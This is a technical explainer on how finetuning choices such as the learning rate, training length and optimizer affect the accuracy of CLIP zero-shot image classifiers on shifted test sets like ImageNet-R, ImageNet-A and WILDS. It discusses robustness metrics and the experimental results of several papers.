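# How finetuning choices change the accuracy of zero-shot image models on shifted data

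## Zero-shot models, finetuning and shifted data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "lemon" or "fire truck". People usually build one by training a neural network on images labelled with those classes. A zero-shot model instead learns from pictures and their captions on the web, and can then sort images into whatever classes a user writes, without needing images labelled with those classes. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

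Zero-shot models lose unusually little accuracy when the kind of picture changes, say from photographs to sketches. But they often do worse on a given task than a model built for it, so practitioners finetune them, which means training them further on labelled images from that task. Finetuning raises accuracy on images like the new training images and often lowers it on other kinds. Researchers are still working on this problem five years after CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) starts from it.

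### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks trained together from scratch (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same size. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of their entry-by-entry products after both are rescaled to length one. It is high when they point in nearly the same direction.

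The training data were 400 million image-caption pairs from public internet sources. Radford and colleagues searched for captions containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so that common subjects would not dominate the data. At each training step, the encoders process 32,768 pairs. Comparing every image with every caption gives a square grid of similarities, in which each row holds one true pair and 32,767 mismatches.

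The contrastive loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question in which the model picks the caption that belongs to an image, and each column as one in which it picks the image that belongs to a caption. The loss is low when the true pairs receive most of the probability, and training adjusts both encoders to lower it. A learned scaling factor controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP's training caps this factor at 100, and at the cap a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability.

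To classify an image, the model matches it to text, as in pretraining. The user writes one sentence, or prompt, per class, such as "a photo of a lemon" or "a photo of a fire truck". The text encoder embeds the prompts, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model predicts the class whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image's. This requires no labelled pictures of lemons, though the pretraining data presumably included many captioned ones.

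The prompts are the same for every image, so the model needs to compute their embeddings only once. If *v* is the embedding of the image and *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the embeddings of the prompts, all scaled to length one, then the score of class *k* is the product *w*ₖ · *v*. If the prompt embeddings are the rows of a matrix *W*, then *Wv* contains the scores of all the classes.

This is a linear classifier, like the last layer of an ordinary image network. Such a layer is called a classifier head, and it is a zero-shot head when its weights are the text embeddings of the class names. Radford and colleagues likewise describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Finetuning can therefore start from *W* and adjust it like any other set of weights.

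The wording of the prompts affects zero-shot accuracy. ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts per class added another 3.5 points.

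With those prompts, the best CLIP model scored 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network that learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. This CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, is named after its image encoder, a large Vision Transformer that cuts a picture 336 pixels wide into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

Stronger models of the same family have appeared since. One of them, SigLIP, replaced the multiple-choice loss with a yes-or-no loss, which trains the model to judge whether each image-text combination in the batch matches. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept that loss and added several other training techniques. Its largest model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet without finetuning, compared with 68.3% for CLIP's smaller ViT-B/16. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports a zero-shot average of 86.6 for ImageNet robustness.

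Research on finetuning has moved more slowly than the models themselves, so much of the evidence concerns models well behind the current best. Morelli and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 experiments on ViT-B/16, a CLIP model from 2021.

### Finetuning and its settings

Finetuning can greatly improve accuracy on tasks where a zero-shot model does poorly. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), it raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14@336px from 28.0% to 73.3% on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images with 62 kinds of building and land use.

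There are two standard ways to finetune a zero-shot image model. Linear probing trains only the classifier head and keeps the image encoder frozen. Full finetuning, often called end-to-end finetuning, updates both the image encoder and the head. Both methods normally minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the training images. The text encoder is usually not used after it has supplied the starting head.

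Full finetuning can change the encoder a great deal. Morelli and colleagues compared a CLIP model's image features before and after finetuning and got 0.40 on a similarity index where identical features score 1.

Researchers assess the effect of finetuning with two measures. Original accuracy is accuracy on test images from the same source as the finetuning data. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on the same task with images from a different source. For example, the model may still have to recognise a lemon, but in a pencil sketch. Most papers call the first ID (in-distribution) accuracy and the second OOD (out-of-distribution) accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues avoid these terms, arguing that a zero-shot model has trained on neither distribution.

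Accuracy on shifted data is different from accuracy on another task. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fully finetuned CLIP on satellite images and then tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 mostly everyday object classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 60.22% before finetuning to an average of 11.28% afterwards. This is a large loss of general ability, but it doesn't measure how well the model would classify satellite images from a new region.

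Training itself proceeds in small steps. Each step takes a batch of labelled images, works out which way every weight should move to lower the loss, and moves it. The practitioner has to choose how this happens:

- The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.
- The number of epochs is the number of passes through the training set.
- The optimizer is the rule that turns the computed directions into moves. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's moves according to its recent gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly as it goes.
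- The starting head can be random, the zero-shot head, or a head from earlier linear probing.
- The loss is usually cross-entropy, though one can also carry on with the contrastive loss from pretraining and update the text encoder too.
- Early stopping means keeping the version of the model from the point in training where accuracy on held-out images was highest.
- The random seed fixes the order of the training images and anything else that chance decides, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different weights.

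There is no agreed recipe for finetuning. By default, Wortsman and colleagues use AdamW with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 10 epochs. They start from the zero-shot head, so the model is identical to the zero-shot model before the first step and any later change is due to finetuning. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead try a range of learning rates, stop early based on original accuracy, and report averages over five runs.

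Radford and colleagues mostly avoided full finetuning when they evaluated CLIP, partly because it requires so many choices. They used linear probing instead, which has far fewer settings to tune, and comparing 66 models on 27 datasets still took 1,782 evaluations.

### What finetuning costs on shifted data

Radford and colleagues found that linear probing on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there by 9.2 points, which they equated with roughly three years of progress in the field, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on seven shifted test sets. They said they could not confidently predict whether full finetuning would have the same effect.

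Wortsman and colleagues finetuned the same model, ViT-L/14@336px, on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five shifted sets. Their zero-shot figure differs slightly from the 76.2% above because they reran the model in their own code.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original accuracy) | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-creation of the ImageNet test set) | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
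| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet Sketch (sketches) | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Full finetuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points, so the gap between the two grew from 3.2 points to 17.6. Errors fell by about 41% on ImageNet and rose by about 18% on the shifted sets. A user who checked only ImageNet accuracy would see a much better model and miss the decline on shifted data.

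Results on individual datasets varied widely around this average. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, which was designed to closely copy ImageNet, but fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. Linear probing achieved 8.6 points of the 9.6-point gain on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on shifted data by only 0.8 points, so the last point of ImageNet accuracy came with a further four-point loss on shifted data.

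Radford and colleagues guessed that zero-shot models are robust because they have never trained on the dataset used to test them. Every dataset has accidental regularities, such as a typical background for a class, that a classifier can exploit to score well on that dataset alone. A zero-shot model has had no chance to learn these regularities, but it can learn them when it is finetuned on the dataset.

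The argument is plausible, but Radford and colleagues gave two caveats. A zero-shot model can still exploit accidental regularities that its pretraining data share with the test set. CLIP's robustness might also come from its large and varied pretraining data, not only from the lack of ImageNet training.

### Two separate questions

Goyal and colleagues write that even subtle differences in finetuning can change accuracy by surprisingly large amounts, both on data like the finetuning set and on shifted data. Published results support this claim.

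Two finetuned versions of the smaller ViT-B/16 have the same original accuracy, 81.3%, but differ in accuracy on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues finetuned the first fully on ImageNet. The second is a standard finetuning result that Morelli and colleagues list from earlier work by Kim and colleagues. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, the first scores 54.9%, about 4.5 points below its zero-shot starting point, and the second scores 59.1%, only 0.4 points below its starting point. On ImageNet-A alone, they are 7.8 points apart.

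Original accuracy does not distinguish these two models. A comparison across research groups cannot identify which setting made the difference, since that requires experiments that vary one setting at a time. But the comparison does suggest that the loss of accuracy from finetuning depends on the recipe, and that a single before-and-after figure, such as the drop from 73.4% to 68.6%, describes only one recipe.

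Finetuning can raise accuracy on the finetuning distribution without lowering it on shifted data. In the table above, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 improved along with accuracy on ImageNet. On FMoW, where the zero-shot model was poor to begin with, finetuning also raised accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the shifted test set, from 23.8% to 46.0%. The trade-off appears where the zero-shot model already did well and the shifted images look unlike the finetuning images.

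One of the two finetuned ViT-B/16 models beats the other on shifted data and is no less accurate on ImageNet, so some of the loss of accuracy on shifted data looks avoidable with better settings. If settings only traded shifted accuracy for ImageNet accuracy at a fixed rate, results would still vary from run to run, but no run would be better than another, and a user would only have to decide which accuracy mattered more. It is harder to say whether all of the loss is avoidable, because even the better model ended slightly below the zero-shot model on shifted data.

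## How accuracy on shifted data is measured

Zero-shot CLIP's shifted accuracy of 73.4% is an average over five test sets, which researchers built by different methods and for different purposes. Full finetuning raised accuracy on one set and lowered it on the other four. This difference is partly due to how each set was built.

### Five test sets for ImageNet models

Each set uses some or all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model finetuned on ImageNet can classify the images without further training.

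| Test set | ImageNet classes | Source of the images | Difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | Flickr, following ImageNet's own procedure | Slightly harder photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | Mostly Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" | Artistic style and texture |
| ImageNet Sketch | 1,000 | Google Image searches for "sketch of" each class | Black-and-white drawings |
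| ObjectNet | 113 | Photographs from crowdworkers | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites | Only photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong |

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to check whether years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated the reported accuracies. The researchers followed ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could, searching Flickr for photographs uploaded in a similar period, paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the ones that showed the class, and keeping ten per class. Models scored roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Later models also lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting to the old test images should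 have made them lose more.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder than the originals. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who marked it as showing its class. The average was 0.71 for the original ImageNet test images and 0.73 for the standard version of ImageNet-V2. On a version built from the images with the highest selection frequencies in the same pool, models scored 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet. Accuracy differs by 14 points between the two versions of ImageNet-V2, although both contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs. ImageNet-V2 therefore tests sensitivity to small differences in difficulty more than the ability to handle a new kind of picture. The size of the drop is also disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 3.6 points after correction for statistical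 bias in how the set was built.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, where the change is much larger. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings, and ImageNet-R consists of the kinds of images they were told to exclude. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for terms such as "origami", "tattoo", "plush object" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them. The researchers chose 200 classes with many renditions and few near-identical classes, since even careful annotators would struggle to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the 30,000 renditions.

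Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet Sketch the same size as ImageNet's standard test set, with 50 images per class. They downloaded 100 search results for each class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset, apparently ImageNet Sketch, with the mirrored duplicates removed. So two of the five sets seem to overlap, and both mainly test whether a model can recognise an object without its usual texture.

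ObjectNet consists of photographs from crowdworkers, with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). For example, a chair might lie on its side. ObjectNet also has its own class names. Wortsman and colleagues found that using these names in the prompts, instead of ImageNet's, can raise zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points. Full finetuning lowered accuracy on ObjectNet by 5.8 points, so the wording of the prompts has a sizeable effect by comparison.

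ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its images were selected using a particular network's mistakes. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs with user-supplied labels and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could occur, and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on confusions reduced those to 1,452, and 80 remained in the end.

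The 7,500 surviving images are still recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%, whereas DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network that played no part in the selection, got about 2% right. But the filtering selected photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, rather than difficult photographs in general. CLIP had no role in the filtering, so ImageNet-A doesn't specially represent CLIP's own weak spots. Finetuning on ImageNet could make CLIP's mistakes more like a ResNet-50's, and its accuracy would then fall more on ImageNet-A than on other sets. This may be one reason ImageNet-A showed the largest loss of the five, though the accuracy figures alone can't establish it.

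Three of the sets cover only part of ImageNet's class list, which complicates comparisons with ImageNet accuracy. A ResNet-50 scores about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 92.1% on the 200 that appear in ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 40 points below the first figure and 56 below the second. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same classes for both scores. *The Many Faces of Robustness* uses it, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also restricts the model's answers to the 200 classes in both tests. Wortsman and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy on the full list, so the 3.2-point gap they found for zero-shot CLIP probably understates how much the shift lowers its accuracy. Comparing a model's scores on the same test set before and after finetuning avoids this problem.

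### Cameras, satellites and hospitals

The ImageNet sets are convenient, but few users need a model trained on photographs to recognize origami. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that come up in practice, and chose the scores with specialists in each field. They also set aside validation data from other shifted sources, which is important for choosing finetuning settings. Three of the datasets are the most relevant to finetuned image models.

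iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The model must choose among 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and the shifted test set has 42,791 from 48 other cameras. For original accuracy, there are 8,154 photographs from the training cameras, taken on different days. A new camera brings different lighting, vegetation and viewing angles, and also a different mix of animals. A model that has learned to associate one clearing with one species will go wrong when the clearing changes.

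The score for iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of the photographs given that label by the model that really show the species, and recall is the share of the species' photographs that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes in the test set, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. If 34% of the photographs are empty and a model labels every photograph "empty", its accuracy is 34%. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 is 51 for "empty" and zero for every other class, so its macro F1 across 182 classes is about 0.3.

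Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare and often the most important to monitor. When they tested a finetuned ResNet-50 on images from new cameras, its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. However, a species with a handful of photographs can noticeably change the score, and the two test sets may not contain exactly the same species.

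FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the satellite dataset, has training images from 2002 to 2013 and shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. The test images also come from different exact locations, but both sets include Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as one of continent as well as time.

The usual score on the shifted images is worst-region accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each of the five regions. A baseline network in *WILDS* reached 53.0% on the later images overall. It scored between 55.4% and 59.1% in four regions but only 32.3% in Africa, which was therefore its worst-region accuracy. The overall accuracy hides the low score in Africa because relatively few of the images come from there. On images from the training period, the same network had scored 69.1% in Africa, better than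 in Asia, Europe or the Americas.

A fall of this kind might come from the shift, or the later images might just be harder. To test this, Koh and colleagues replaced half the training images with images from the later period and left the test images unchanged. Worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so training only on the earlier period accounted for at least 16 points of the loss.

The task in Camelyon17 is to predict whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three Dutch hospitals and the shifted test patches from a fourth, which Koh and colleagues chose because its slides looked the most different. Half the patches contain tumour, so they could use ordinary accuracy. A network trained from scratch scored 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on those from the test hospital. It scored 84.9% on patches from a fifth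 hospital, used for validation, so accuracy at a new hospital depends a good deal on the hospital.

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in the random seed. A single run that beats another by five points is therefore weak evidence for a better method, and Koh and colleagues ask anyone who submits results to provide ten runs.

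### Effective and relative robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on shifted images. If a new model is more accurate on shifted images than an old one, it may be more robust, or it may just be a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to distinguish these two cases.

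Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. The conditions included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but not ImageNet-R or ImageNet Sketch. Seventy-eight of the models were standard ones, trained on ImageNet alone without special measures for robustness. When the team plotted these models' original accuracy against their shifted accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line, with an *r*² of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

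The line predicts what shifted accuracy an ordinary model with a given original accuracy would have. If β(*x*) is the prediction for original accuracy *x*, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

ρ(*f*) = shifted accuracy of *f* − β(original accuracy of *f*).

An ordinary model has a ρ near zero. A model with a ρ of 5 points scores 5 points higher on shifted data than we would expect from its accuracy on the original data.

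The line is straight only after Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the number of correct answers per error. This scale spreads out accuracies near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. It also keeps the line from predicting an accuracy above 100%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty *t* and each classifier a skill *s*, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − *t*). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half where skill matches difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

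accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ puts accuracy on the probit scale, which has nearly the same shape as the logit scale. This gives (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. The same holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so plotting the probit accuracies on the two sets against each other also gives a straight line. If the second set is harder but equally varied, the line has a slope of 1 and a negative offset.

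Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation. It assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard, which is plausibly false for zero-shot CLIP. A sketch may be hard for a network that has seen only photographs but easy for one that has seen many sketches on the web. This difference would put CLIP above the line.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't fit a single line. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger models. Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50, the network whose errors were used to choose the images.

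In a made-up example, the line is logit(shifted) = logit(original) − 1. A model with 76% accuracy on the original data gives 3.17 correct answers per error. Subtracting 1 on the logit scale divides this ratio by *e*, about 2.72, which leaves 1.16 correct answers per error, or 53.8% accuracy on the shifted data. The table applies the same line to three invented models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
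|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76% | 73% | 53.8% | +19.2 points |
| Finetuned, recipe A | 86% | 69% | 69.3% | −0.3 points |
| Finetuned, recipe B | 86% | 75% | 69.3% | +5.7 points |

Recipe A lowers shifted accuracy by 4 points but effective robustness by 19.5, because the line predicts higher shifted accuracy for a model with 86% original accuracy. Recipe B raises shifted accuracy by 2 points but still lowers effective robustness by 13.5. Recipe B is therefore better than the zero-shot model for a user who needs correct answers on shifted images, even though it loses most of that model's unusual robustness.

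For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a treatment causes. The relative robustness of finetuning is −4 points for recipe A and +2 for recipe B. They argue that a useful treatment should score above zero on both measures, since a model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. They found this among networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to pixels. On a test that scores the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had lost 8.5 points of accuracy.

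Real finetuning results can resemble recipe B. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted a line in ordinary percentages: shifted accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. The zero-shot ViT-L/14@336px had an original accuracy of 76.6%, for which the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 64.8%. The model scored 70.5%. Full finetuning raised its original accuracy to 86.2%, for which the line predicts 75.5%, and the model scored 76.8%. Shifted accuracy therefore rose by 6.3 points while effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3. The 1.3-point figure is rough because the best model used to fit the line had an original accuracy of only 83%.

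Even 5.7 points is high compared with the results of earlier models. Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on shifts like ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

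The maximum possible effective robustness shrinks as original accuracy rises. With the made-up line, a model with 76% original accuracy could score at most 46.2 points above the prediction, and one with 99% could score at most 2.7 points above it. Some decline is therefore expected when finetuning makes a model very accurate on the original distribution. But the maximum is still 30.7 points at 86%, so it doesn't explain the fall to −0.3 in the example.

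A simpler measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps on shifted data. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) calls an accurate model robust if it keeps at least 90%, and reports that CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept 93.8%. The ViT-L/14@336px of Wortsman and colleagues kept 95.8% before full finetuning and 79.6% after. This ratio doesn't require a collection of baseline models, but unlike the line, it doesn't account for how hard the shifted images are for an ordinary model.

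### What an average hides

The 4.8-point loss of shifted accuracy in that experiment is an average over five test sets, with changes ranging from a gain of 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2 to a loss of 12.3 on ImageNet-A. Without ImageNet-V2 the average loss would be 7.6 points, and without ImageNet-A it would be 2.9. The usual average weights each set equally, regardless of size or kind, and two of the five consist largely or entirely of artwork. This convention is reasonable for comparing recipes on equal terms, but the result depends on which sets are included. For a user whose images resemble ObjectNet's, the ObjectNet figure is more relevant than the average.

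The five sets also share one finetuning dataset, ImageNet itself, a limitation that the newer ImageNet-RIB benchmark addresses by finetuning on other sets.

### Strong and weak starting points

Finetuning lowers accuracy on shifted data mainly where the zero-shot model already does well, as FMoW illustrated. Goyal and colleagues' scores for the smaller ViT-B/16 show how much the effect differs between datasets. Each cell of the table gives the score on the original distribution first and the score on shifted data second.

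| Dataset and score | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and its five shifted sets (accuracy) | 68.3 / 58.7 | 79.9 / 57.2 | 81.4 / 54.8 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 8.7 / 11.0 | 44.5 / 31.1 | 48.1 / 35.0 |
| FMoW (accuracy; worst region for shifted data) | 20.4 / 18.7 | 48.2 / 30.5 | 68.5 / 39.2 |

On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy on shifted data is 58.7% before finetuning, and full finetuning lowers it by 3.9 points. On iWildCam, its macro F1 on new cameras is 11.0 before finetuning, and full finetuning more than triples it. CLIP's training data presumably included few captioned camera-trap photographs of animals such as black-fronted duikers, so it has little robustness to lose. Finetuning has to teach it the task, and much of what it learns about the animals also helps at other cameras.

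Which of the two standard methods does better on shifted data also depends on the dataset. Full finetuning gives 2.4 points lower shifted accuracy than linear probing on the ImageNet sets, but higher shifted scores on both WILDS tasks, by 3.9 points on iWildCam and 8.7 on FMoW. Linear probing leaves the image encoder frozen, which protects features that already work on sketches and sculptures but helps less when those features don't yet distinguish the classes.

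On WILDS, full finetuning also improves scores on shifted data, but by less than on the original distribution. It adds 39.4 points of macro F1 at the training cameras and 24.0 at new ones. The zero-shot model scores slightly higher at the new cameras than at the training cameras, whereas the finetuned model scores 13.1 points lower. On FMoW, the gain is 48.1 points on the original distribution and 20.5 on shifted data, although part of that gap arises because the shifted score counts only the worst region.

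The zero-shot score is hard to beat on the ImageNet sets and very easy to beat on iWildCam and FMoW. A finetuning recipe that beats it on ImageNet-R has kept or improved an ability that CLIP already had. Almost any recipe will beat it on iWildCam, so the useful comparison there is between finetuned models.

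## Experiments that vary the learning rate, training length and optimizer

Researchers finetuned one model many times, changing a single setting each time. Varying the learning rate changed accuracy on shifted data by about 8 points, and on some datasets the choice of optimizer had a larger effect.

### The learning rate

Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, training length and optimizer when finetuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Their default recipe starts from the zero-shot head and uses AdamW with batches of 512 images, so ten epochs take about 25,000 steps. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first 500 steps, then falls along a cosine curve for the rest of training. A stated learning rate, such as 3 × 10⁻⁵, is the peak value.

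With 10 epochs of training, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data was up to 8 points higher with the lower rate. Increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 8 points.

The default run, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, scored 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 53.8% on the five shifted datasets. If the reported differences are relative to that run and that average, the other runs scored roughly as follows.

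| Peak learning rate | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 76% | about 62% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 81% | up to about 62% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.3% | 53.8% |

On these estimates, finetuning at a low learning rate improves accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted data. Shifted accuracy rises by about 4 points at the lowest learning rate, and may stay near that level up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ while ImageNet accuracy climbs another 5 points. A further tenfold increase in the learning rate adds almost nothing to ImageNet accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy by up to 8 points. So a gain on ImageNet doesn't bring a fixed change in shifted accuracy, and the default recipe's 4.3-point loss on shifted data relative to the zero-shot model looks largely avoidable.

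The two middle rows are rough because they are based on rounded differences and the phrase "as much as 8". They are also averages that include ImageNet-V2, where finetuning improves accuracy even at the default learning rate. A run at 3 × 10⁻⁶ could therefore beat the zero-shot model on average but still lose accuracy on a dataset such as ImageNet-A.

Two other models in the same paper fit this pattern. Wortsman and colleagues finetuned ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP but pretrained on different data, at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and its average accuracy on shifted data rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.0%. At the same learning rate, a large Vision Transformer pretrained on 300 million labelled images improved from 65.3% to 69.8%. But CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px lost almost 5 points at 3 × 10⁻⁵. These models differ in much more than the learning rate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

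One plausible reason for the effect is that the learning rate limits how far the weights can move. When a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, AdamW moves that weight by about the learning rate at every step. The sum of the learning rates over all 25,000 steps is therefore a rough limit on how far a weight can move, about 0.38 for a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.038 for a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Most weights move much less because their gradients change direction, but the lower learning rate still keeps the model closer to its zero-shot starting point.

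### Training length, regularization and augmentation

Halving the number of epochs halves the sum of the learning rates, so shorter training also tends to keep the weights near their starting values. Wortsman and colleagues found that moderate changes in the number of epochs, like changes in the learning rate, can substantially affect accuracy on shifted data, and that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the difference.

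They also tried to keep the model near its starting point directly, by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, θ₀ for the zero-shot weights, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, so it pulls each weight back towards its zero-shot value, and pulls harder the further the weight has moved. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero instead, which does not specifically preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

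Lower learning rates, fewer epochs, early stopping and this penalty all gave different combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data. None matched the best combinations from averaging weights, the idea behind WiSE-FT.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the sweep with more data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images that make them harder for a model to memorise, to check whether a high learning rate does less harm when the images vary more. The default recipe only crops a random square from each image. The repeat added horizontal flips and changes of colour, and they found similar trends.

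The linear probing experiments covered more settings because each run takes little compute. They compared four options: no regularization, weight decay, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Each option got 64 runs with randomly drawn settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 1. The experiments then took the settings with the best original accuracy and added a term to keep the model close to the zero-shot model. This term either penalised distance from the zero-shot head, as above, or trained the head to match the zero-shot model's outputs as well as the labels, which is called distillation. The distance penalty did slightly worse than distillation in most cases.

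### SGD and AdamW

All the ViT-B/16 runs that varied the learning rate or the number of epochs used AdamW. SGD is still common for finetuning because it needs less memory. SGD with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients to smooth the steps, takes 12 bytes per weight during training, while AdamW takes 16.

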